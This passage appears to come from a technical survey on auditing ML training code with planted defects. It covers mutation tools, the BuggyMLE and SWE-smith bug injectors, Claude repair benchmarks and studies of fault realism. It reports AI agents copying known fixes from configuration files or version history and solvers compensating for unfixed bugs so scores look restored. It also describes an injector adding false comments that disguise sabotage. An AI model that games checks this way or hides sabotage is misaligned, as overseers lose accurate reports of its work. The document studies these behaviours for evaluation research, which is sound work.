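The effect-size threshold excludes differences that are real but tiny. If the mutant averaged 97.95 per cent, 250 runs of each would give a p-value of about 0.03, but d would be only 0.2. At the default of 20 runs, a threshold of 0.5 excludes nothing extra in a t-test, because a p-value below 0.05 already requires a d of about 0.64. The threshold starts to matter at a little over 30 runs of each.

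An auditor could use this procedure to verify planted defects, including some that Wu and colleagues' three-standard-deviation rule misses. In this example, that rule would require a score below 97.4 per cent, so it would reject a defect that is easy to detect with 20 runs. However, about one harmless edit in 20 will show a significant difference by chance, or one in 40 if the auditor counts only drops. An auditor who tries 100 harmless edits should therefore expect a few to end up in the answer key unless he retests those that show a significant difference.

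### Equivalent and trivial mutants

An equivalent mutant always gives the same output as the original, so no test can kill it. In the leap-year function, replacing "the remainder equals 0" with "the remainder is less than 1" changes the program's text but not its output. Panichella and Liem (2021) note in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

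Neural networks have equivalent mutants too. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) tried DeepCrime's validation operator on 17 small programs and found that it left the trained weights unchanged in 13. A program that only prints the validation score learns the same weights without it, so the operator can change the model only if the program uses that score, for example to decide when to stop training.

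DeepCrime treats a mutant as probably equivalent if even the training data cannot kill it. Humbatova and colleagues reason that a model is most sensitive to the examples it learned from. An auditor needs a similar check, because an equivalent mutant in the answer key would count against every reviewer who rightly ignored it.

A trivial mutant is one that almost any input can kill. DeepCrime estimates a killing probability for each input, which is the share of paired runs in which the original model is right and the mutant is wrong. If the original classifies a photograph correctly in all 20 runs and the mutant gets it wrong in five, the killing probability is 0.25. Humbatova and colleagues call a mutant trivial if its average killing probability over the training data is at least 0.9. This threshold is lenient, because a classifier of ten bird species reduced to random guessing would still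 be right a tenth of the time, so it would only just count as trivial, and only if the original made no mistakes on the training photographs.

The most useful mutants for grading a test set lie between these extremes, and DeepCrime searches for them by varying the size of the change. When the change is deleting training data, it first deletes 99 per cent. If the data used for testing kill that mutant, it tries 49.5 per cent, and it keeps halving the range until it finds the smallest deletion that produces a mutant they still kill. Suppose the training data kill every mutant with at least 5 per cent of the examples missing, and the test data kill only those with at least 25 per cent missing. The test set's score for this operator is then (0.99 − 0.25)/(0.99 − 0.05), or 0.79.

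Developers can use surviving mutants to improve a test set. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, built a tool that generates inputs which the original models handle correctly and surviving mutants do not. Adding these inputs increased the test sets' ability to detect mutants by 63 per cent on average. To imitate an unknown fault, they also held back one mutant at a time while generating inputs from the others. The enlarged test sets killed the held-back mutant 82 per cent of the time, which suggests that the new inputs can detect more than the faults they were made for. However, the held-back mutants also came from DeepCrime's operators, so this is weaker evidence about kinds of fault that DeepCrime cannot make.

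### The cost of retraining

An auditor who used all 24 operators with five settings each would have 120 mutants. At 20 training runs per mutant, plus 20 for the original, that makes 2,420 runs. For a bird classifier that trains in an hour on one machine, they would take about 100 days.

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski cite a comparison by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Mutation analysis took more than 123 hours with DeepCrime and less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, which changes the finished model and so needs no retraining. In *MUFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap on four other models. DeepCrime took an average of 20,545 seconds (nearly six hours) to make one mutant, compared with 23 seconds for DeepMutation++.

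Choosing mutants more carefully saves some of this time. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of real faults to select operator settings that gave realistic mutants that were hard to kill. On a fourth collection, the selection reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6 per cent while keeping typical levels of realism and difficulty. Halving the work in the bird classifier example would still leave about 50 days of training.

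### Changes to a finished model

The family of tools that needs less computation edits the weights or layers of an already trained model. MuNN, proposed in the same year as DeepMutation, has five operators that delete or replace neurons (the small units that make up a layer), activation functions, biases and weights. DeepMutation++, which grew out of DeepMutation, has eight operators for ordinary networks and nine more for recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. The first eight can add random noise to weights, shuffle a neuron's weights, block a neuron or reverse its effect, swap two neurons, and remove, add or duplicate a layer.

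Kim and colleagues found that these operators give erratic results. Two mutants made by applying the neuron-reversing operator to the same digit-reading model differed in accuracy by 44 percentage points. When they made 20 mutants this way from one model, at least one was right and at least one wrong on 99.97 per cent of the training images. The layer-removal operator produced only mutants equivalent to the original digit-reading model, because it could remove only dropout layers, which are inactive after training.

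MuFF, the tool built by Kim and colleagues, makes gentler changes. One operator selects a small share of the weights and multiplies each by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.25, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.6. A second operator does the same to the outgoing weights of selected neurons. Neither operator can reverse a weight's sign. Kim and colleagues suspected that sign reversals were one reason for the drastic changes in behaviour. MuFF searches for small values of λ that still produce a killable mutant, and it makes more copies of the mutant until their average performance is stable, up to a limit of 100.

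To compare tools, Kim and colleagues made a weak version of each test set by removing its most informative cases, such as those the model was unsure about. A good mutant should survive the weak set but not the strong one. They measured sensitivity as the fall in mutation score from the strong set to the weak set, divided by the strong-set score. MuFF's average sensitivity was about 60 percentage points higher than DeepMutation++'s and 25 points higher than DeepCrime's. MuFF took 339 seconds per mutant and was about 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

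The sensitivity figures may slightly overstate MuFF's sensitivity. Kim and colleagues assigned a sensitivity of 100 per cent whenever the search found no stable mutant that was killable with the weak set, and in some preliminary tests this happened because none of the candidates was stable. They also found instability in DeepCrime. For a network that estimates where an eye is looking, 20 runs were too few to give a stable average for any mutant with a missing activation function.

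TensorMutation is designed to combine the speed of editing weights with faults that come from real mistakes. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski used 11 of DeepCrime's operators to make 25,252 pairs of models from 71 small classifiers, each pair consisting of an original and its retrained mutant. They then trained a separate network on most of these pairs to predict how each operator changes the weights. Given a new model and an instruction such as "lower the learning rate", the network predicts the changes and adds them to the weights, producing a mutant without retraining.

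TensorMutation tested its predicted mutants on nine classifiers kept out of the training. For each input, it took the probability that the input kills the predicted mutant and the probability that it kills the real one. The score was the sum of the smaller probabilities divided by the sum of the larger ones, so identical mutants would score 1. The median score was 0.23. Random weight changes of the same size scored 0.13, but TensorMutation beat them on only five of the nine classifiers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median error in the predicted weight changes was 1.03, on a scale where predicting no change gives 1.

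So the method reproduces only a small part of what retraining does. On programs with real faults, its mutants resembled the faults significantly more than DeepMutation++'s mutants did, but not significantly more than DeepCrime's mutants or the random changes did. Ahmed and colleagues tested only small, simple classifiers. Statistical killing also still requires several trained copies of the original model.

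Every tool in this family has a more basic drawback for a code audit. The fault exists only in the finished model's weights, so the training code contains no defect for a reviewer to find.

### Panichella and Liem's objection

Panichella and Liem question whether changing training data or weights is mutation testing. They compare training to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first, then revises the program until enough of them pass. In their comparison, the labelled examples are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer and the finished model is the program.

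Ordinary mutation testing changes the program and leaves the tests alone. In Panichella and Liem's view, an operator that mislabels training photographs changes the tests instead, because the training data are the tests from which the algorithm builds the model. Operators that edit the finished model do change the program, but some imitate mistakes that the algorithm would never make. For example, a training library follows a fixed procedure and will not duplicate a layer halfway through. Panichella and Liem consider edits to the model's structure in the code ambiguous, because that code can be seen either as a program or as a specification for the real program, which is the model.

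They also doubt that two assumptions behind mutation testing hold for neural networks. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs close to the correct version, so small edits resemble their mistakes. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. But for a neural network, nobody knows what the correct model is, and a perfect fit to the training data is usually a sign of overfitting, which means learning accidents of the examples instead of general patterns. It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Retraining with no change can produce a very different model, while noise in a few pixels may have no effect.

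The first part of the objection is easy to answer in a seeded-defect audit, because the auditor can state that the training pipeline is the program under test. A line of code that mislabels photographs is then a defect in the program, whatever role the labels play during training. If the auditor edits the data file instead, a reviewer who sees only the code cannot find the fault, so the auditor must either supply the data or leave such faults out.

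The doubts about the two assumptions are harder to answer. An auditor who plants small, separate edits hopes that a reviewer who finds them would also find larger, more complex mistakes. DeepCrime makes only one kind of change at a time, while *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* notes that a real faulty program can have several faults at once. Applying the tool repeatedly could imitate some of these combinations, but the statistics used to decide whether a mutant is killed cannot show whether a reviewer who spots single faults would also spot combinations.

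### Test data and readers of code

A mutation score measures the quality of test data, so it cannot be used as the detection rate of a person or model reading the code. A killed mutant shows that accuracy on the test data has changed, but not which line caused the change. A reviewer has to find the line, and may do so without knowing how much harm it does.

A defect can therefore be hard to detect by testing the trained networks but easy to detect by reading the code. If a line of the data-loading code discards 1 per cent of the training photographs, the loss of accuracy may be too small to detect in 20 runs. If it discards 50 per cent, the test photographs will probably kill the mutant. To a reader, the two versions differ only in a number, and both are easy to catch if a comment above the line describes it as using all the data. So DeepCrime's search for mutants that are hard to kill is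 a poor guide to which defects are hard to find by reading.

Even a perfect mutation score gives no assurance about native defects, because the tool compares every mutant with the original program, which contains the same defects.

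## Planting bugs in whole repositories with language models

DeepCrime's operators can make only the changes that its programmers foresaw, but a language model can read a program and plant a bug wherever one would fit. Wu and colleagues, at Google and two American universities, built BuggyMLE on this idea. Their purpose was to test and train AI models rather than to audit reviewers, and they wanted repair tasks of adjustable difficulty because the strongest models were already close to the top score on many existing benchmarks. BuggyMLE produced 6,674 faulty versions of 222 repositories (a repository is the set of files that makes up a software project). The faulty versions contain nearly 260,000 lines of planted code in total.

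### Injection without a list of bugs

An AI agent called the injector explores and edits a copy of the repository. It has a quota of files, lines and hunks (unbroken blocks of changed lines) to change, but no catalogue of bug types to choose from. Raising the quota makes the repair harder while the project and its data stay the same.

Scripts then check that the edited version meets the quota and either crashes or lowers the score enough to satisfy the three-standard-deviation rule. A version that runs to the end must also report a valid score. When an attempt fails, the agent gets a diagnosis and tries again, up to five times.

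One of the repositories trains a model to identify the author of a passage of text. Its ten planted bugs include these:

- The program cuts training passages to 120 characters but leaves test passages whole.
- It fits the model to only every fourth training document.
- It raises the probabilities it submits to the power of 1.8, which exaggerates the model's confidence.
- It uses a smoothing constant of 5.0 instead of 0.2.
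- It chooses a setting called the temperature by looking at accuracy.

The temperature changes how concentrated the probabilities are, but not which author has the highest one. Every temperature therefore gives the same accuracy, which is enough to show that the last line is a mistake. The smoothing constant is only a poor setting unless something in the repository shows that the code's author intended 0.2. The injector plants both code defects and poor settings, so an auditor who used the method would have to separate them.

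The injector also often adds a comment that gives a plausible reason for the faulty line, as it did for 46.9 per cent of the bugs in the text competitions. A false comment makes the wrong value look deliberate. Such bugs may suit a test of whether reviewers catch sabotage, but they are poor imitations of accidental mistakes.

### Telling bugs from decoys

An accepted version may contain dozens of edits, and the check shows only that their combined effect is harmful. A second agent works out in two passes which edits are responsible.

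In the first pass, it ranks the edits by expected harm, placing changes to the loss, the optimiser or the labels ahead of changes to logging or unused code. It then undoes them in that order, rerunning the program after each step, until the score returns to its normal range. If the score recovers once six of nine edits are undone, those six are enough to account for the damage.

In the second pass, the agent applies each edit alone to the clean code to distinguish the verified bugs from the decoys. Edits that raise the score get a separate label.

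Testing edits one at a time can miss bugs that arise only from a combination of edits. Suppose one edit corrupts an unused copy of the bird labels, and another makes the program read that copy. Neither edit affects training alone, so the second pass would mark both as decoys, but together they cause the model to train on wrong labels.

Before filtering, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues contained 364 planted bugs in 22 repositories. Of these, 97 (26.6 per cent) did not materially change the test score, and 94 of the 97 changed at most the validation score. The label "decoy" therefore covers edits that make a program calculate its validation score wrongly, which are still defects because the program's author meant the score to be right. An auditor who counted reports of these edits as false alarms would penalise reviewers for correct reports.

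### The benchmark

The 22 repositories are based on competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. *MLE-bench* had collected 75 of these competitions to test AI agents, and Wu and colleagues used its smaller "Lite" set. That set supplies data and a grading script but no other code, so they built a working repository for each competition. Half of the clean repositories scored above the median human competitor.

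They then planted an average of 16 or 17 bugs in each repository and removed them one at a time, saving the versions with ten, five and one verified bugs left. For the hardest level, they doubled the size of each repository and planted between 23 and 60 bugs. The four levels contain 88 tasks in total.

The agent that attempts the repair, called the solver, may run any command and edit any file, for up to 80 turns. It is not shown the clean code or any description of the bugs. Wu and colleagues describe its prompt but do not quote it. The prompt contains the objective, a description of the competition, the required format of the predictions, and the clean code's score. The solver has to run the faulty program to learn what it does.

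Before the solver starts, the system deletes any files that contain the answers. In benchmarks without this precaution, agents have copied existing fixes. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), researchers at Northwestern University found that one agent read a configuration file that pointed to the correct repair, then reproduced the repair exactly. Another agent searched the project's version history and copied an earlier, related fix almost line for line. An auditor who seeds a real codebase has the same problem, because the codebase's history normally includes the clean version.

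A task counts as fully repaired if the repair passes three checks. The repaired program must reach at least 99 per cent of the clean score. It must still run the parts of the repository that contained the bugs, so the solver cannot write a new program that bypasses them. Finally, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 compares the code at each bug's location with the answer key and must find a genuine fix for every bug.

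### Results

Wu and colleagues tested 14 models, including several they had trained themselves. The table shows results for three Anthropic models, in percentages. "Score recovered" is the repaired program's score as a share of the clean score, capped at 100 and averaged over tasks.

| Model | Measure | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | About 50 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Tasks fully repaired | 95.5 | 31.8 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
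| | Bugs fixed | 95.5 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 54.9 |
| | Score recovered | 99.8 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Tasks fully repaired | 90.9 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| | Bugs fixed | 90.9 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| | Score recovered | 95.5 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 64.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Tasks fully repaired | 77.3 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Bugs fixed | 77.3 | 75.5 | 73.2 | 54.6 |
| | Score recovered | 89.5 | 75.2 | 71.1 | 41.3 |

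Each model attempted each task once, so small differences mean little. At ten bugs, Opus 5.5 fully repaired three of the 22 tasks and Sonnet 5.5 repaired seven. The Claude models also ran with extended thinking switched off, so they might do better in ordinary use.

### Why the score recovers when bugs remain

With ten bugs planted, Opus 5.5 recovered 92.2 per cent of the score but fully repaired only 13.6 per cent of the tasks. Part of this gap arises because Wu and colleagues calculate recovery by dividing the repaired score by the clean score, which credits a solver for performance that the bugs never destroyed. If planted bugs cut the bird classifier's accuracy from 90 per cent to 72, a solver that did nothing would have a recovery of 80 per cent. A solver that undid half of the damage, raising accuracy to 81 per cent, would have a recovery of 90 per cent.

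The gap remains under a stricter measure. Opus 5.5 regained at least 99 per cent of the clean score on 14 of the 22 ten-bug tasks (64 per cent). On 11 of those 14, the repair failed one of the other checks, apparently almost always because at least one bug remained. Wu and colleagues explain that strong models make up for the remaining bugs by improving the program elsewhere. For example, a solver could leave in a line that discards a tenth of the bird photographs and regain the lost accuracy by training for longer. The clean programs left plenty of room for improvement, and on 10 of the 22 tasks Opus 5.5's version ranked higher than the clean one.

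The same pattern appeared in a separate experiment with more tasks. On 190 other repositories with about ten planted hunks each, Claude Opus 5 recovered the clean score in 69 per cent of its runs, but it both recovered the score and fixed the verified bugs in only 53 per cent.

A few unfixed bugs can cause most of the loss in score, so a model that fixes more bugs can still recover less of the score. At the hardest level, Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86.3 per cent of the bugs and recovered 64.3 per cent of the score, while Opus 5.5 fixed 54.9 per cent and recovered 77.8 per cent.

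Ordinary software has a similar gap. The Northwestern researchers tested AI models on 112 real security bugs. Help Net Security reports that the newest model's repairs stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time, but passed the tests that the project's maintainers had written for the fix only about 61 per cent of the time.

### Why full repair becomes rare

If a solver fixes each bug independently with probability p, it fixes all n bugs with probability pⁿ. Opus 5.5 fixed 21 of the 22 single bugs, so p would be 0.955. It should then fully repair about 79 per cent of tasks with five bugs and 63 per cent of those with ten, but it fully repaired 31.8 and 13.6 per cent.

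Nearly all of the shortfall comes from a lower repair rate per bug. Opus 5.5 fixed 82.7 per cent of the bugs in the five-bug versions and 80.9 per cent in the ten-bug versions. With those values of p, the formula predicts full repair of 39 and 12 per cent of tasks, close to the observed rates. The result to explain is therefore that the model fixed a smaller share of bugs when there were more of them.

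Chance may explain some of this difference. A solver that fixes 83 per cent of bugs in the long run would fix at least 21 out of 22 about one time in eleven. The single bugs may also have been easier than average, since each was the one left after Wu and colleagues removed the others. A direct test would compare how often a solver fixes the same bug alone and alongside others.

With more bugs, the score is also a weaker sign that the solver has finished. The solver normally has to fix a single bug before the score recovers, but with ten bugs the score can recover while several remain. Opus 5.5 ended every attempt at these levels before running out of turns, which fits the idea that it stopped because the score looked right. Other models may not behave this way, as Haiku 5.5's rate per bug hardly changed between one bug and ten.

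Mistakes by the judging model would lower the figures further. If it wrongly rejected 2 per cent of genuine fixes, a flawless repair of ten bugs would fail 18 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues' blind human check tested their realism ratings, not the judging model's verdicts on fixes.

The assumption that fixes are independent does not hold at the hardest level. If Opus 5.5 had fixed each bug there independently with a probability of 54.9 per cent, its chance of fixing every bug in even a 23-bug repository would have been about one in a million. It did so in two repositories, so the bugs it missed must have been concentrated in the others.

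The share of planted bugs that a reviewer finds is a better figure for an auditor to publish than the share of repositories in which the reviewer finds every bug. The second figure falls as the auditor plants more bugs in each repository, even if the reviewer is just as good at finding each one.

### Bugs that leave the validation score intact

All the models fixed bugs that lowered the validation score much more often than bugs that didn't show up in it, such as the planted shift in the label numbering, which ruined only the test score. A solver sees only the validation score, so the clean score in its prompt helps only if the bug makes the two differ.

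The clean score can even mislead. In a task on detecting insults, the one planted bug added random noise to the final predictions. The program's validation score was 0.804, and the clean score given in the prompt was 0.809. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with about nine billion weights, treated that harmless difference as the bug. It adjusted an unrelated setting and finished without opening the file that contained the actual bug.

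Wu and colleagues then trained the same small model on faulty versions of other repositories. The trained version checked the code that writes the predictions and removed the noise by its sixth turn. Bugs at this stage of the pipeline were the hardest for most models. The untrained Qwen model fixed 4 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 5 fixed 19 per cent, Opus 5.5 fixed 76 per cent, and the trained Qwen model fixed 83 per cent.

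The trained model may have partly learned where BuggyMLE tends to put bugs. But it also solved 33 per cent of real problems from public software projects, up from 24 per cent before training, so at least some of the skill was general. An auditor should still be wary of comparing a reviewer that has practised on one injector's bugs with one that has not.

### Realism

Claude Opus 5 rated each of the 364 planted bugs from 1 to 5 by how easily a competent engineer could have introduced it by accident. The average rating was 3.4. The model gave the lowest rating to 21 bugs that looked like open sabotage, such as a line justified by an invented fact about the data.

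One highly rated bug, planted in a program that identifies dog breeds, left the network in evaluation mode during training. Some layers behave differently in training and in evaluation, so a program has to switch the network back to training mode after every check on the validation data. The planted version switched to training mode only once, before the first pass, so part of the network stopped adapting for the last 44 of the 45 passes.

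A machine learning practitioner rated 30 randomly chosen bugs without seeing the model's ratings and judged 27 of them plausible in real code. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent, and that range does not account for possible disagreement between experts.

Every model examined bug by bug repaired the most realistic bugs, those rated 4 or 5, least often. In a separate count of surviving planted lines, Claude Sonnet 5 had completely removed 16 per cent of these bugs, compared with 27 or 28 per cent of the less realistic ones. If realistic bugs are also harder for reviewers, an audit that uses crude bugs will overstate how many real mistakes they catch.

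The pattern may have another cause. Wu and colleagues describe the typical realistic bug as a plausible but poor modelling choice, such as discarding too many negative examples, which nobody could identify as an error just by reading the code. Solvers may leave these lines alone because nothing in the repository shows that the author wanted something else. An expert who noticed the misplaced training mode, however, would know it was wrong. An audit could distinguish between the two explanations by scoring each kind of bug separately.

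### What separates repair tasks from an audit

BuggyMLE counts the bugs a solver repairs, which can differ from the number it would report in an audit. A reviewer may notice a bug without being able to fix it, and a solver may remove one without noticing it, for instance by rewriting the whole file. Wu and colleagues also recorded how many bug sites each solver edited. The strongest models edited nearly all of them, but an edit at the right place is only indirect evidence that the model detected the bug.

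The solvers are also told that the program needs repair and how well it should perform, a target that someone reviewing a routine change doesn't have. On the author-identification task, the trained Qwen model edited eight files in one turn and reached a validation loss of 0.4289. It compared this with the clean program's 0.4156, concluded that bugs remained, and went on to fix all ten.

Such information can greatly change a result. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 searched ordinary software for 21 known bugs. It found 11 when it reviewed the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug violated. A target score reveals less than a rule does, but it still gives the solver a reason to keep looking.

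All 88 tasks contain bugs, so the benchmark cannot measure a model's false alarm rate, which is how often it would report a bug in sound code. The benchmark penalizes unnecessary edits only if they lower the score or break something. The trained Qwen model made an unnecessary edit while removing the noise from the insult detector and still got full credit.

An auditor could reuse BuggyMLE's planted bugs by mixing seeded repositories with clean ones, withholding the target score, and asking for a list of defects and their locations.

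### Planting bugs in ordinary software

BuggyMLE adapts a method from general programming. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted more than 50,000 bugs in 128 Python repositories, mainly to produce training tasks for AI agents. They created the bugs by asking a language model to insert them into functions or rewrite functions from a description, applying random rule-based changes, undoing past improvements to the code, and combining the resulting bugs. The collection cost $1,360.

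They kept a planted bug only if it made at least one previously passing test fail, and discarded any bug that made the tests take longer than two minutes. This check takes much less compute than BuggyMLE's because it doesn't require training a model. When they asked the language model for a bug, the result broke a test 56 per cent of the time. When they asked it only to rewrite a function, without mentioning bugs, the rewrite still broke a test 35 per cent of the time. The rewrites that broke tests could be useful in an audit of AI-written code because they contain mistakes a model made while trying to write correct code.

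The solver in SWE-smith gets more help than the solver in BuggyMLE. For each bug, it receives a report that a language model has written in the style of a user's complaint, with code that reproduces the problem. It has to find the cause of a known symptom, whereas a reviewer has to discover that there is a problem.

Later projects try to make the planted bugs more realistic. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model to plant bugs, using real bug fixes in reverse. *SWE-Hub* (2026) has an agent alter code that other parts of the program depend on, so that the failure appears elsewhere.

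SWE-smith and SWE-Hub accept only bugs that a project's existing tests can catch. Much of the danger in training code comes from mistakes that no test detects. BuggyMLE can include some of these mistakes because it measures the trained model's performance.

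## Whether planted defects resemble real ones

If a reviewer finds 70 per cent of the planted defects, the auditor would like to conclude that the reviewer also finds about 70 per cent of the real ones. Software testers have made similar inferences since the 1970s, and several groups have checked these inferences by comparing artificial faults with real faults that developers had already found and fixed.

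### Two premises

Inferences from planted defects to real ones rely on two assumptions that Panichella and Liem doubt for neural networks. One is the competent programmer hypothesis. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume that the programmer understands the task and therefore writes a program that is at least "close" to correct. Someone writing a leap-year function might forget that 2000 was a leap year, but is unlikely to write a function that calculates the phases of the moon.

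DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that testers can save work by relying on the coupling effect, which means that tests for simple errors often uncover complex ones too. A program that allows 1,000 small edits also allows 499,500 pairs of edits, which a tester who trusts the coupling effect can ignore.

The effect has exceptions. In OpenAI's accident, a check for gibberish would probably have caught the flipped reward alone, but not the flipped reward and flipped penalty together.

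### Mutants and hand-planted faults

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults in one program and with hand-planted faults in seven others. The first program, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had about 5,900 lines and 38 known real faults. The other seven, the Siemens suite, had between 137 and 513 lines each. Ten people had planted the faults in them, trying to make them as realistic as possible.

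Andrews and colleagues made mutants of all eight programs by changing whole-number constants, swapping operators, negating conditions and deleting statements. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and measured what share of the faults each set detected.

On Space, the average test set detected 75 per cent of the mutants and 77 per cent of the real faults. On the Siemens programs, it detected between 90 and 99 per cent of the mutants, but its detection rate for the hand-planted faults was 6 to 34 percentage points lower.

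The planted faults may have been too hard to find mainly because of how the suite's creators selected them, rather than because people tend to plant such faults. The creators discarded about 38 per cent of the original faults because at least 350 tests detected each one, and another 18 per cent because they were too hard to detect. An auditor who drops easy defects to make an audit more demanding will similarly get a detection rate that is too low to apply to native defects.

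The close match on Space is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a single program. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the comparison on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults.

Just, Jalali and colleagues describe that replication in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, a much larger study from 2014. They collected 357 real faults from five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines, and made 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took a set of tests that missed it and added one test that exposed it. If the added test also killed a mutant that the original tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant.

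Seventy-three per cent of the faults had at least one coupled mutant. This was partly because the extra test often ran code that no earlier test had reached. When it reached no new code, it killed only two more mutants on average, and in 40 per cent of these cases it killed none.

Just and colleagues then examined the 95 faults without a coupled mutant and found that better mutation operators could have imitated 32 of them. In one of these 32, a program raised 2π to the power −dim/2, where dim was the number of dimensions, stored as an integer. Java drops the fraction when it divides integers, so for three dimensions the program used −1 instead of −1.5. An operator that changes one type of number into another could produce this mistake.

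For the other 63 faults, more than a sixth of the total, Just and colleagues found no suitable operator. In 37 of these, the developer had used a wrong algorithm and had to modify or replace it. Such programs may not be as close to correct as the competent programmer hypothesis assumes. This favours using a language model to plant bugs, since, unlike a fixed rule, it can write a plausible but wrong algorithm.

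Just and colleagues found that test sets that detected a real fault tended to kill more mutants than test sets that missed it, even when they counted only mutants in code that both sets ran. Mutants can therefore be useful for ranking test sets even if the share of mutants killed is a poor estimate of the share of real faults detected. An audit might similarly rank reviewers correctly but give the wrong detection rate for native defects.

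### Looking alike and behaving alike

Some tools try to make planted faults realistic by making them look like real ones. In *Syntactic Vs. Semantic similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2021) tested whether faults with similar text also behave alike. They used four tools for planting faults and 509 real faults from 15 Java projects.

To compare the text, they used the BLEU score, which measures how many short sequences of words or symbols two passages share. To compare behaviour, they looked at which tests failed, using the formula

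similarity = (tests that fail on both) ÷ √(tests that fail on the planted fault × tests that fail on the real fault)

If a planted fault makes four tests fail, a real one makes nine fail, and three tests fail on both, the similarity is 3 ÷ √(4 × 9), or 0.5. It reaches 1 only when both faults make exactly the same tests fail.

One of their examples is a method that removes an item from a list and returns its contents, or returns nothing if there was no item. In the real fault, the developer forgot to check whether there was an item. A simple mutation operator replaces the check's condition with "true", so the check always passes. The two faulty methods behave identically, yet their BLEU score is only 0.48.

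Across all the faults, Ojdanic and colleagues found no link between how similar a planted fault's text was to the real fault's and how similarly the two behaved, except where a tool had copied the real fault exactly. Many planted faults with almost the same text as the real one behaved quite differently.

The table shows how often each tool produced at least one mutant that made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault. The DeepMutation in this table is not the neural-network tool of the same name.

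| Tool | How it plants faults | Real faults matched in behaviour | Real faults copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Hides one word or symbol and has a language model fill the gap | 60.4% | 0.4% |
| PiTest | Applies simple fixed rules | 46.9% | 0.6% |
| IBIR | Reverses common repairs in places suggested by a bug report | 43.0% | 5.6% |
| DeepMutation | Uses a network trained on about 787,000 bug fixes in reverse | 6.9% | 0.6% |

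These shares depend partly on how many mutants each tool made. PiTest made about 2,200 per real fault and DeepMutation made about nine. On average, between 3.5 and 5 per cent of each tool's mutants matched the real fault's behaviour. A mutant that fails to match one particular fault may still resemble another, so this low rate does not mean the other mutants are unrealistic.

The results also suggest that textual similarity has a small effect on whether a mutant behaves like the real fault. The quarter of PiTest's mutants with the most similar text included at least one that matched the real fault's behaviour in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for the least similar quarter. Ojdanic and colleagues attribute the most similar quarter's higher rate to exact copies, but PiTest copied fewer than 1 per cent of the faults exactly, so copies cannot explain most of the difference.

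### Planted bugs that are too easy

Researchers often use planted bugs to compare fuzzers, which search for inputs that crash a program. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) reports running eight fuzzers on 20 faulty programs, using more than 80 years of processor time in total. A tool called LAVA planted most of the bugs. A typical LAVA bug crashes the program when certain bytes of the input equal a particular number.

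The fuzzers could exploit this pattern. In one set of 24-hour experiments, a popular fuzzer called AFL found fewer than 3 per cent of the planted bugs. When Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in each program, it found about three quarters.

The programs also contained at least 50 native bugs that people had already reported publicly. None of the fuzzers found any of them.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the native bugs corrupt memory without reliably crashing the program, and Bundt and colleagues ran the fuzzers without the memory checker that would have revealed the damage. All 17 native bugs in one program required command-line options that the experiment didn't use. In a later experiment by others, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in another program, called file.

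The position of the bugs is better evidence. In three of the programs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. To reach either of two native bugs in `file`, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside that easily reached code.

Native bugs may be hard to reach partly because testers have already removed the easy ones. Developers had been fuzzing the file utility for years before the experiment. The same probably applies to training code that several colleagues have read and run, where the remaining native defects are the ones they all missed. Nobody has had a chance to catch a newly planted defect, so a reviewer's detection rate for planted defects could be too high an estimate of their rate for native ones. The Siemens faults would make the estimate too low.

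### Real faults in neural networks

Mutation tools for neural networks had little evidence of this kind until December 2025. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski compared mutants with 86 real faults from four public collections. Of these, 19 were in training data (missing values and duplicates, for example) and 67 were in training programs. All the programs sorted inputs into classes, as the bird classifier does.

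For each fault, the researchers started with the corrected program or data and made mutants with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. They trained the corrected version, the faulty version and each DeepCrime mutant five times. DeepMutation++ made its mutants by altering the five trained models from the corrected version.

They then calculated DeepCrime's killing probability for each test input t, here the share of the five paired runs in which only the original is right. It is written K_M(t) for a mutant M and K_F(t) for the real fault. Two measures compare these probabilities across all test inputs:

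coupling strength = Σ min(K_M(t), K_F(t)) ÷ Σ K_M(t)

overlap = Σ min(K_M(t), K_F(t)) ÷ Σ max(K_M(t), K_F(t))

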